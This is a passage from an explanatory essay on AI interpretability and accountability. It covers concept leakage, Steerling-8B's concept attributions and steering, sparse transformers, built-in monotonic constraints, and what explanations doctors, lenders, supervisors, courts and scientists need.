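where H(*y*) is the uncertainty about the outcome and I is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. The *ĉᵢ* are the model's values and the *cᵢ* the true ones. In the digit example, H(*y*) is one bit and the true concepts remove none of it. An accuracy of 69% means that the two predicted concepts together removed at least 0.11 bits.

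An obvious remedy is to round every concept to 0 or 1, which would erase the difference between 0.97 and 0.93. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that models with rounded concepts can't leak, by definition, if the developer trains the concepts separately from the task. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount about the data. Alshami and colleagues found that rounded concepts leaked less, but models that used them were often less accurate and were harder to train.

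Accuracy on the concepts is also weak evidence that a model uses the right parts of an image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) found that learned concepts didn't appear to correspond to anything meaningful in the image. Five years later, Alshami and colleagues found that models with accurate concepts still often used the wrong parts of an image.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a good test for leakage. The researchers shuffled the concept labels among the training images and retrained each model. A model that still predicts well must be getting its information from something other than the concepts. The paper's new design and a model with rounded concepts scored at or near chance, but an existing design, LF-CBM, stayed almost as accurate as before. A regulator could ask a lender for this test, though someone would have to pay for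 the retraining.

### Steerling-8B

A language model needs far more concepts than the ten that may be enough to grade a knee. Madsen and colleagues built a library of 33,732 concepts for Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' language model with 8 billion weights. They had another language model tag 44 million short passages, merged about 500 million tags into concepts, and trained a smaller network to label the whole training text. In a pilot study, people rated how well each label fitted the words associated with its concept, without knowing whether a person or the automatic process had written it. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, and the labels written by people averaged 3.50.

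Most of Steerling-8B is a transformer, the usual kind of network for language. Its last layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, *h*, from which an ordinary model would directly calculate a score for each possible next token. Steerling-8B first splits the list into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + ε.

Here *k* combines the known concepts, which have names. Another 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learned without labels, make up *u*, and ε is whatever remains. Because the last step is linear, the score for a token *y* splits the same way:

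ℓ*_y* = *k*·*W_y* + *u*·*W_y* + ε·*W_y*,

where *W_y* is the model's list of weights for that token. Each part of *k* and *u* belongs to a single concept, so the split continues down to individual concepts. In the final model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute to any one token.

Suppose the token "refused" gets a score of 5.0, with 2.6 from known concepts (1.7 from "consumer credit" and 0.9 from "formal letters"), 1.9 from unknown concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Madsen and colleagues count both known and unknown concepts, so they would report that concepts account for 90% of this score, although the known concepts, which are the ones with names, account for only 52%. The actual average they report for the finished model, 89.3%, also includes unknown concepts.

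The split is exact, but any number can be written exactly as two chosen parts plus a remainder. The split's usefulness depends on how small the remainder is and whether the names are accurate. Madsen and colleagues randomly deleted the remainder during training to discourage the model from relying on it. They kept it in the final design because a small test model without it scored about 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. The split also covers only the last step, so it shows that "consumer credit" raised the score for "refused", but not how the 32 earlier layers turned a customer's letter into "consumer credit".

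Leakage also remains possible, even when a model has room for unnamed concepts. In a small test, Mahinpei and colleagues built data from three independent concepts, labelled two and left a spare slot for the third. The spare slot didn't reliably pick up the missing concept, and the labelled slots still carried information that didn't belong to them. Madsen and colleagues penalise linear overlap between the known and unknown parts, which is reasonable because the last step is linear. However, their measure of this overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when they trained the model to follow instructions. The measure also wouldn't detect a known concept that carries extra information of its own.

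### Inputs, training data and steering

Steerling-8B can also trace an output to the words in the prompt. It learned to write by filling in blanks, so it has a trained response to a missing word. To measure a word's influence, the software changes the word's internal code from "blank" to the real word in small steps and adds up how fast the output score changes. A blank is a better starting point than an arbitrary substitute that the model was not trained on. But training covered only blanks and real words, not the blends between them.

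The software traces an output to training data by searching about 11 billion passages for those most similar to it. Madsen and colleagues say this shows similarity, not causation. A publisher whose article ranked at the top would have reason to investigate, but the model might have written the same text without training on that article.

Because each concept has its own direction inside the model, a user can also steer the output by adding some of that direction while the model runs. At first this worked poorly, and for about a third of the less common concepts it had no effect at any strength. Madsen and colleagues then trained the model to respond to such changes. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, another language model scored each resulting text from 0 to 2.

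| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering, early model | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, early model | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering, early model | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

On average, steering brought out the concept more strongly than a written request did, but produced noticeably worse text. A lender that suppressed "nationality" in such a model would make the topic come up less often, but could not promise that nationality had no effect on the output, since the same information might reach it through an unknown concept or the remainder.

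### What the design costs

Madsen and colleagues tested whether concepts make a model less capable by training smaller models with and without them, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that concepts reduce capability only slightly and that the reduction doesn't grow with scale. They used the small models to predict a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and its actual loss was 2.72. The concept module takes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

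The trend is also biased because the concept module made up most of the smallest models. This made them unusually bad for their size, so the larger ones seem to improve faster than they otherwise would, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. Their results are good evidence that the penalty didn't grow over the range they tested, but weaker evidence about much larger models.

They also compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, whose developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B but behind the other four, and about 11% below the six models' average of 57.8%. The version trained to follow instructions fell further behind, scoring 33.6% on a different set of tests, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five peers. Neither comparison isolates the concepts' effect on performance, because the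 models also differed in training data and computing power.

All of these results come from the developer, Guide Labs. But it has released the model, so outsiders can change a concept, rerun the model and see whether the score moves as the split predicts. Checking the 33,732 names would be much harder.

### Networks with few connections

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each unit connected to only a few others. They then removed everything the model didn't need for a particular simple task, such as closing a quotation in a computer program with the same kind of mark that opened it. The few units and connections that remained were simple enough for people to follow from input to output.

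This gives a fuller account than Steerling-8B because it covers the computation, not only its last step. It also needs no list of concepts prepared in advance. But it explains one small task at a time, and making the weights sparser made the models less capable. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model in the proofs of inference described earlier, has thousands of times that number. Gao and colleagues also reported early results on using sparse models to explain existing dense ones, which would avoid the need to build a large language model this way from the start.

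### Control without understanding

People can also limit what a system does even if they can't explain how it works. *Controllable AI* (Kieseberg et al., 2023) proposes this as an alternative to "trustworthy" AI, arguing that deep networks are too hard to explain for trust to be a realistic requirement. It puts more weight on detecting a loss of control and dealing with it. Our lender might send every application to a person for review if the network's weekly refusal rate suddenly doubled, even if nobody yet knew why.

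A stronger kind of control is to build a rule into the network that training cannot break. Suppose the lender wants to guarantee that more debt never lowers an applicant's risk score. In its network, a unit's output never falls when the unit's total rises, so the guarantee holds if the 500 weights leading out of the debt input and all 750,500 weights in the later layers are positive. Extra debt then can't lower any total in the first layer, so it can't lower any total in the next, and so on up to the score. To keep each of these weights positive, the computer adjusts a number *v* during training and uses e*ᵛ*, which is always positive, as the weight.

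This proves the rule for every possible file, and an examiner with the weights only has to check 751,000 signs. That is far easier than testing a finished network with up to 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations of active units. However, the simple version also forces each extra $1,000 of debt to raise the log-odds by at least as much as the $1,000 before. If the first few thousand dollars actually matter most, the network can't learn that. Designers can avoid this limitation by using other functions in some units.

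The guarantee would make explanations more useful. The applicant with a low income and a missed payment couldn't tell from her SHAP values whether the lender used the sensible model *f* or the absurd model *g*. Every model that fits those values gives people with one problem some score *t* and people with neither problem a score of −2*t*. Suppose the lender had built its model so that removing a problem could never raise the score. Then −2*t* can't be greater than *t*, so *t* is at least 0 and people with neither problem score 0 or less. The lender refuses only people who score above 0.5, so she would know that fixing both problems would get her the loan. She still wouldn't know whether fixing one would be enough, because *t* could be anything from 0 to 1.

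The rule about debt leaves plenty unprotected:

- It holds only if everything else stays the same. If the applicant pays off $8,000 from her savings and the network also looks at savings, her score could go up.
- It doesn't say how much her score will fall. Paying off the debt might make no difference at all.
- It covers only debt. The network could still penalise people who went to certain colleges.
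- It doesn't correct the label. A network trained to imitate loan officers would still imitate them, as far as the rule allowed.

Somebody also has to think of the rule. A hospital could have built a pneumonia model in which asthma never lowered the predicted risk, but only after a doctor had noticed that patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk in the data.

### A readable model in charge of a language model

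*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes a similar kind of control for language models, called Glassbox AI. The language model would read documents, but a Bayesian network would do the reasoning. This network is a diagram of named variables and the links between them, with probabilities attached. Experts and officials would agree on it in advance.

In his hypothetical example, someone applies for a benefit. The language model processes the file and identifies the applicant as unemployed but possibly having a regular income. The Bayesian network links employment to income, so it flags the conflict, and the software runs the language model again on the evidence about income. The second run finds no regular income. The network then combines this result with residency and 18 months of contributions, and calculates a probability of 0.87 that the applicant is eligible.

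Leonelli wants the network to treat the language model's readings as evidence, not as facts. Suppose only 10% of unemployed applicants have a regular income, and the language model finds a phrase in an unemployed applicant's file that is three times as likely to appear in the files of those with a regular income as in the files of those without. The odds that this applicant has a regular income rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. If the network had accepted the reading as fact, the probability would have risen to 100%.

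The design resembles a concept bottleneck, since an opaque network fills in named values and a readable model works from them. As with a concept bottleneck, an applicant who saw an incorrect value for "regular income" in the record could make a strong challenge by producing a bank statement. She could also argue that the diagram misstates the law.

However, nobody can yet build the system as described. Leonelli considers the step from language to variables unsolved. A language model might consistently miss the way some applicants describe their circumstances, and nobody could tell this from the diagram. There is also no sound way to turn a language model's internal scores into the probabilities that the Bayesian network needs. He also warns that if officials get the diagram wrong, the system will produce coherent, detailed records that are mistaken, and people may defer to these more than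 they would to a bare answer from a language model.

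## What kind of accountability does each field need?

A person who has been refused a benefit wants officials to apply the law correctly, and may have to persuade a tribunal that the officials didn't. A patient mostly wants the right diagnosis. Evidence that satisfies one may be of little use to the other, so the best way to hold a system's operators to account depends on who is asking and what they have to decide.

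### Medicine: is tested accuracy enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a doctor deciding whether to act on a network's diagnosis should care about how accurate the system has proved to be, not whether anyone can explain it. He was writing about areas of medicine where the underlying causes are poorly understood. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, quotes London's warning that putting explanation first "can result in harms to patients whose diseases go undiagnosed".

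Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by criticising the explanation tools. A heatmap may show that a network responded to part of a lung, but not whether it responded to signs of pneumonia or to something irrelevant in the same place. Doctors tend to assume that it responded to the signs they would have looked for. The researchers recommended thorough testing, including on patients from other hospitals, instead of relying on explanations of individual predictions.

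Clinicians still have good reasons to want explanations. A doctor knows things about her patient that the network doesn't, and it's hard to combine that knowledge with a diagnosis that comes without an explanation. She also has to discuss treatment with the patient. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Clinicians found them useful in 20 of the 22 studies that assessed this, and explanations increased trust in 24 of 33.

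Their effect on diagnosis was less impressive, especially for heatmaps and other attributions, which 37 of the studies examined. In one of the stronger studies, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The last gain could easily be due to chance, and when a heatmap changed a surgeon's mind, the change was a mistake 31% of the time. In another study, 45 emergency doctors saw predictions with heatmaps during their normal work and didn't change their diagnoses. Showing doctors similar past cases looked more promising, but the evidence is limited. In one study of only 16 doctors, it raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%.

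Explanations in words did better in a recent randomised experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. One group worked alone, and the others got one of three kinds of help from GPT-4, now an old language model.

| Help from GPT-4 | Accuracy compared with no help | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
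|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors. That is plausible when the comparison is with the list of five, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the bare answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. The advantage over the bare answer remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant among cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. GPT-4 alone did better than any group of radiologists, which gives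 some support to London's view.

Explanations have not reliably protected doctors from bad advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they saw biased predictions with explanations, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

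According to *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking an answer less work than blindly accepting it. A heatmap over a lung barely reduces the doctor's work. But if the software reports that a nodule in the upper left lobe has grown from 6 to 9 millimetres since March, she can measure it on both scans. Such an explanation can help her even if it doesn't reflect how the network reached its answer, because she is checking a claim about the patient.

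Buijsman objects to London on different grounds, arguing that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In one experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time with the advice and 55.5% without it, mainly because they usually kept their own answer when the system disagreed. People can also trust a system too much. In another experiment, 181 recruiters did worse with an 85% accurate system than with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when a supposed AI system suggested the right rating, but only 45.5% when it suggested the wrong one.

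This objection holds against testing the system alone, but not against testing outcomes. Researchers can test doctors and software together. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI help and 65% without. Such trials should measure patients' health, because software can predict the wrong target well, as the software that ranked patients by future cost did. A good trial is the best evidence for a hospital choosing a system, but it helps a doctor less with an unusual patient, and there an explanation she can check is still useful.

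### Credit: the applicant, the validator and the supervisor

Three people might question our lender's network, and each needs different evidence. The refused applicant has to decide whether to challenge the decision, change her finances or try another lender. She needs her file, a way to test changes to it, and an accurate account of what counted against her. The network's average accuracy is of little use to her. Unlike a doctor and her patient, she and the lender may want different things, so she also needs someone else who can check the lender's answer.

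Large banks usually have validators, who test a model independently of the team that built it. A validator has to decide whether the bank can rely on the model, and she can do this mostly by comparing predictions with results. If the bank approved 10,000 loans with an average predicted default risk of 4%, it should expect about 400 defaults. If borrowers default independently of one another, chance will rarely move that number by more than about 40, so 520 defaults would be strong evidence that something is wrong. The model may be faulty, or a recession may have hit many borrowers at once. Feature attributions could help the validator find out which, and if they mislead her, she has the access to check what they suggest.

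Refusals are harder for her to check, because the bank never sees whether those applicants would have repaid. The bank could approve some of them at random. At a default risk of 0.10, it expects to lose $100 per loan, so approving 500 such applicants would cost about $50,000. It would learn their true default rate to within about 2.6 percentage points, which is enough to expose a large error but not to tell a risk of 0.10 from one of 0.08.

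The supervisor is a public official who oversees many lenders and can order changes or impose fines. She needs to know the model's error rates for different groups and how each lender built its model. *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) points out that a lender can explain the label its model predicts, its training data and how staff should use the score, even when nobody can explain the network's calculations.

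Organisations often buy such models instead of building them, and Strandburg warns that confidentiality agreements can keep the development records even from the buyer. A validator may therefore be unable to find out what label the model was trained to predict. A supervisor with legal powers could demand the records from the seller. She could also notice when several lenders use the same purchased score, so that one mistake shuts an applicant out of all of them. The applicant and any single bank's validator are unlikely to notice this.

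### Courts and public administration: an explanation owed to citizens

Judges and welfare officers exercise public power, and some philosophers think officials owe people an explanation whether or not it prevents mistakes. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that good results alone don't justify power over others. Those who hold it must also keep to proper limits and procedures and have the right to exercise it, which in a democracy comes from the public's authorisation. But citizens can't enforce limits if they can't tell whether officials are keeping to them, and they can't meaningfully authorise something they know nothing about. Lazar therefore proposes a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that officials are using their power legitimately and with proper authority.

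Lazar illustrates this with a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret, and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders you to pick up some litter. The computer did choose him, but he cannot show it. Lazar thinks the town has therefore failed to give the constable any authority over you.

On this view, officials owe explanations mainly to the community and only partly to the person affected. They don't have to explain every decision as long as they can when asked, and explaining the whole system is often enough. If publishing the details would be dangerous, they can explain them to the public's representatives in private. Lazar's list of what to explain includes the rules the system applies, the data behind it, the chain of authority and how easily a small change would alter the result. A regulator would want to verify much of this, so his argument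 supports inspecting how people built a system at least as strongly as it supports explaining individual outputs.

One of his examples is Robodebt, an automated Australian system that averaged people's incomes over time and sent them notices to repay benefits. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if she earned $1,000 a fortnight all year, including while she was on benefits, so she seems to owe money. The rule was simple, and explaining it made clear that the government had no right to apply it.

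Lazar replies to London that if accuracy were all that mattered, people would have no reason to object to a wise and kind dictator. He accepts that patients may reasonably choose a treatment that works over one that doctors can explain. But in medicine, he says, researchers can measure results in trials, patients often have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients share the goal of making the patient better. Officials who use predictions about people often lack all three advantages. For example, nobody can find out whether a defendant would have reoffended if a judge had not sent him to prison.

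Judges also need to know the reasons behind a score to use it well. Strandburg notes that an official can apply a fixed blood alcohol limit without knowing the basis for it, but has to know the basis for a recommended sentence to decide sensibly whether to depart from it. For example, if a defendant has just had a serious injury that makes reoffending unlikely, the judge has to know whether the score already reflects the injury. The judge in the Loomis case could not have known this about COMPAS.

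### Keeping the decision with an official

Buijsman concludes that organisations should avoid systems whose output is nearly the same as the final decision, because people then only check the machine's output. Organisations can still use an opaque system for other work, as long as somebody can explain the final decision without referring to the system.

He gives three examples. One system suggests which tests would help doctors decide whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, but leaves the diagnosis to them. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI system read each mammogram separately, and the woman could be called back for more tests if either flagged a concern. At a health insurer, software pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore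 get reasons from the employee who rejected it.

A welfare office could copy the insurer by approving clear cases automatically and having officials decide the others without seeing a score. People could then still contest a refusal. But being selected for review can itself do harm, even if an official later explains the decision well. The Dutch tax authorities' model also sent cases to officials who never saw the reasons for the scores, and it selected people partly by nationality. Even when officials make the final decision, the office still needs to verify how the system chooses cases.

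### Can explanations make citizens more dependent?

Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that a counterfactual explanation tells someone how to get the decision she wants, but also lets the state steer her behaviour without justifying the rule it applies. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency telling parents what they must change to keep their child. They would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. She makes a similar point about an American policy, announced in March 2025, of using AI to find students whose visas the government would revoke over their social media posts. A student who learned which phrases to avoid would know how to stay, but not whether the government was right to treat those phrases as support for terrorism.

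The problem with more technical disclosure is that citizens can't interpret a model's parameters or SHAP values without experts, who often work for the companies that build these systems. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child neglect or abuse to investigate. The county published much of its data and invited outside studies. Researchers then disagreed about whether the tool was racially biased, and Pamuk thinks the people most affected never got a proper public account of the county's aims and trade-offs.

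She proposes that officials justify the system as a whole. They would have to say what it is for, why they chose its target and constraints, how well it meets them, and who gains or loses. Her best example is the formula that the British government used to predict school exam grades in 2020, when it cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. The formula didn't use machine learning. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools did worst. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with past years. People could see how those aims had produced the pattern. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator resigned.

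Pamuk argues that this case also exposes a weakness in Lazar's theory. The formula was properly authorised, followed rules and broke no discrimination law, yet the public reasonably rejected it as unfair. That is a good reason to require more than legal procedure. But Lazar also requires power to serve justified ends, so he doesn't claim that legitimacy and authority are enough. Pamuk's proposal still depends on experts, because somebody has to check the officials' figures. It also doesn't tell a parent in Allegheny County why her own family received its score, which she needs to know in addition to the public justification.

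### Are human judges any less opaque?

Nobody can observe a judge's reasoning directly, and judges may not know their own motives. It can therefore seem unfair to demand that software give explanations that people can't give either.

Strandburg replies that the law requires officials to give reasons precisely because human minds are inscrutable and prone to bias. It doesn't require an accurate report of their thoughts. Writing down reasons can expose gaps in an argument, and other people can test those reasons against the evidence and the law. Lazar adds that institutions can show what procedure they followed, what evidence they used and whether they treated similar cases alike, without examining anyone's private motives.

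These replies work for human decisions but don't extend to software, because a judge who gives a reason is under pressure to follow it, even if it doesn't describe her thoughts. She may change her mind while writing, and lawyers can quote her words back to her in the next case. A language model could write equally good reasons for a network's score, but writing them wouldn't change how the network scores the next person. The network's operators would have to show that the reasons match what the network computes, or let an official make the decision and take responsibility for it.

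People can also test a network in ways they can't test a judge. They can rerun it with one fact changed, or check thousands of its decisions under identical conditions. It seems reasonable to demand this extra evidence where it is available, even though no court could demand it of a human.

### Science: explaining the model or explaining nature

Scientists answer mainly to other scientists, who have to decide whether to believe a result or build on it. If someone claims only that a network predicts well, testing it on new data may be enough to check the claim. But researchers often explain the network hoping to learn about nature. They might find, for example, that it relies on the activity of a certain gene and conclude that the gene helps cause a disease.

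Oh and Jin argue that this conclusion doesn't follow, even if the network is perfectly reliable and the explanation is perfectly faithful. Scientists check reliability by comparing the network's predictions with what happens, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the network. Neither check involves comparing how the network works with how nature works.

For example, a dropped ball falls about 5 metres in one second, 20 metres in two and 45 metres in three. One program calculates the distance by squaring the number of seconds and multiplying by 5. Another adds 5, 15, 25 and so on, with one number for each second. Both programs give the same answer for every whole number of seconds, but faithful explanations of them would describe different procedures, and neither would mention gravity.

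The same problem can arise with medical images. The networks that relied on markers in chest X-rays did worse at new hospitals, which helped to expose the fault. Oh and Jin consider a harder case, in which a network relies on how patients are positioned, and every hospital researchers can test positions sick patients differently from healthy ones. This network would make the same predictions as one that relies on the lungs, so researchers could never tell the two apart with more data of the same kind. They would need an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They could edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way, but only if they knew enough about the disease and the hospitals.

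Oh and Jin therefore separate an account of how something could possibly work from an account of how it actually works. Explaining a network can at best suggest how something could work, and scientists need outside knowledge to tell a serious hypothesis from an accident of the data. To establish how it actually works, they need further evidence, such as an experiment on the gene itself. Building known causes into the network helps, but the scientists have then supplied that knowledge themselves. A readable model doesn't establish causes either. The pneumonia model correctly showed that patients with asthma died less often, but asthma had not protected them.

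This objection applies only to drawing conclusions from explanations without other evidence. An explanation that picks out five promising genes from 20,000 could still save years of work, even if experiments later rule out four of them.

### The four fields compared

| Field | Explanation of an output | Outcome testing | Verification of the build | Readable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Useful if a doctor can check it against the patient; heatmaps rarely improve diagnosis | Most important, because trials can measure how patients fare when doctors use the system | Important, because a wrong label or a shortcut can survive ordinary tests | Valuable for patient records, where doctors can spot dangerous patterns; harder to build for scans |
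| Credit | Essential for the applicant, who may need to correct her file or change her finances | Essential for the validator, because the bank loses money if the predictions are wrong | Essential for the supervisor, who can't learn the label or data from individual decisions | Strong candidate, because the inputs are familiar and lenders can measure any loss of accuracy |
| Courts and public administration | Essential, because people must be able to answer the case against them | Necessary but not sufficient, because an accurate system may still lack legal authority | Essential, because citizens need to know which rule officials applied and who authorised it | Strongest case, because citizens and officials need to be able to argue about the rule itself |
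| Science | Useful for suggesting hypotheses, but can't confirm them | Sufficient for claims about prediction, but not for claims about causes | Essential, because other scientists need the data and methods to find hidden flaws | Helpful for stating a hypothesis, but can be just as wrong about causes |
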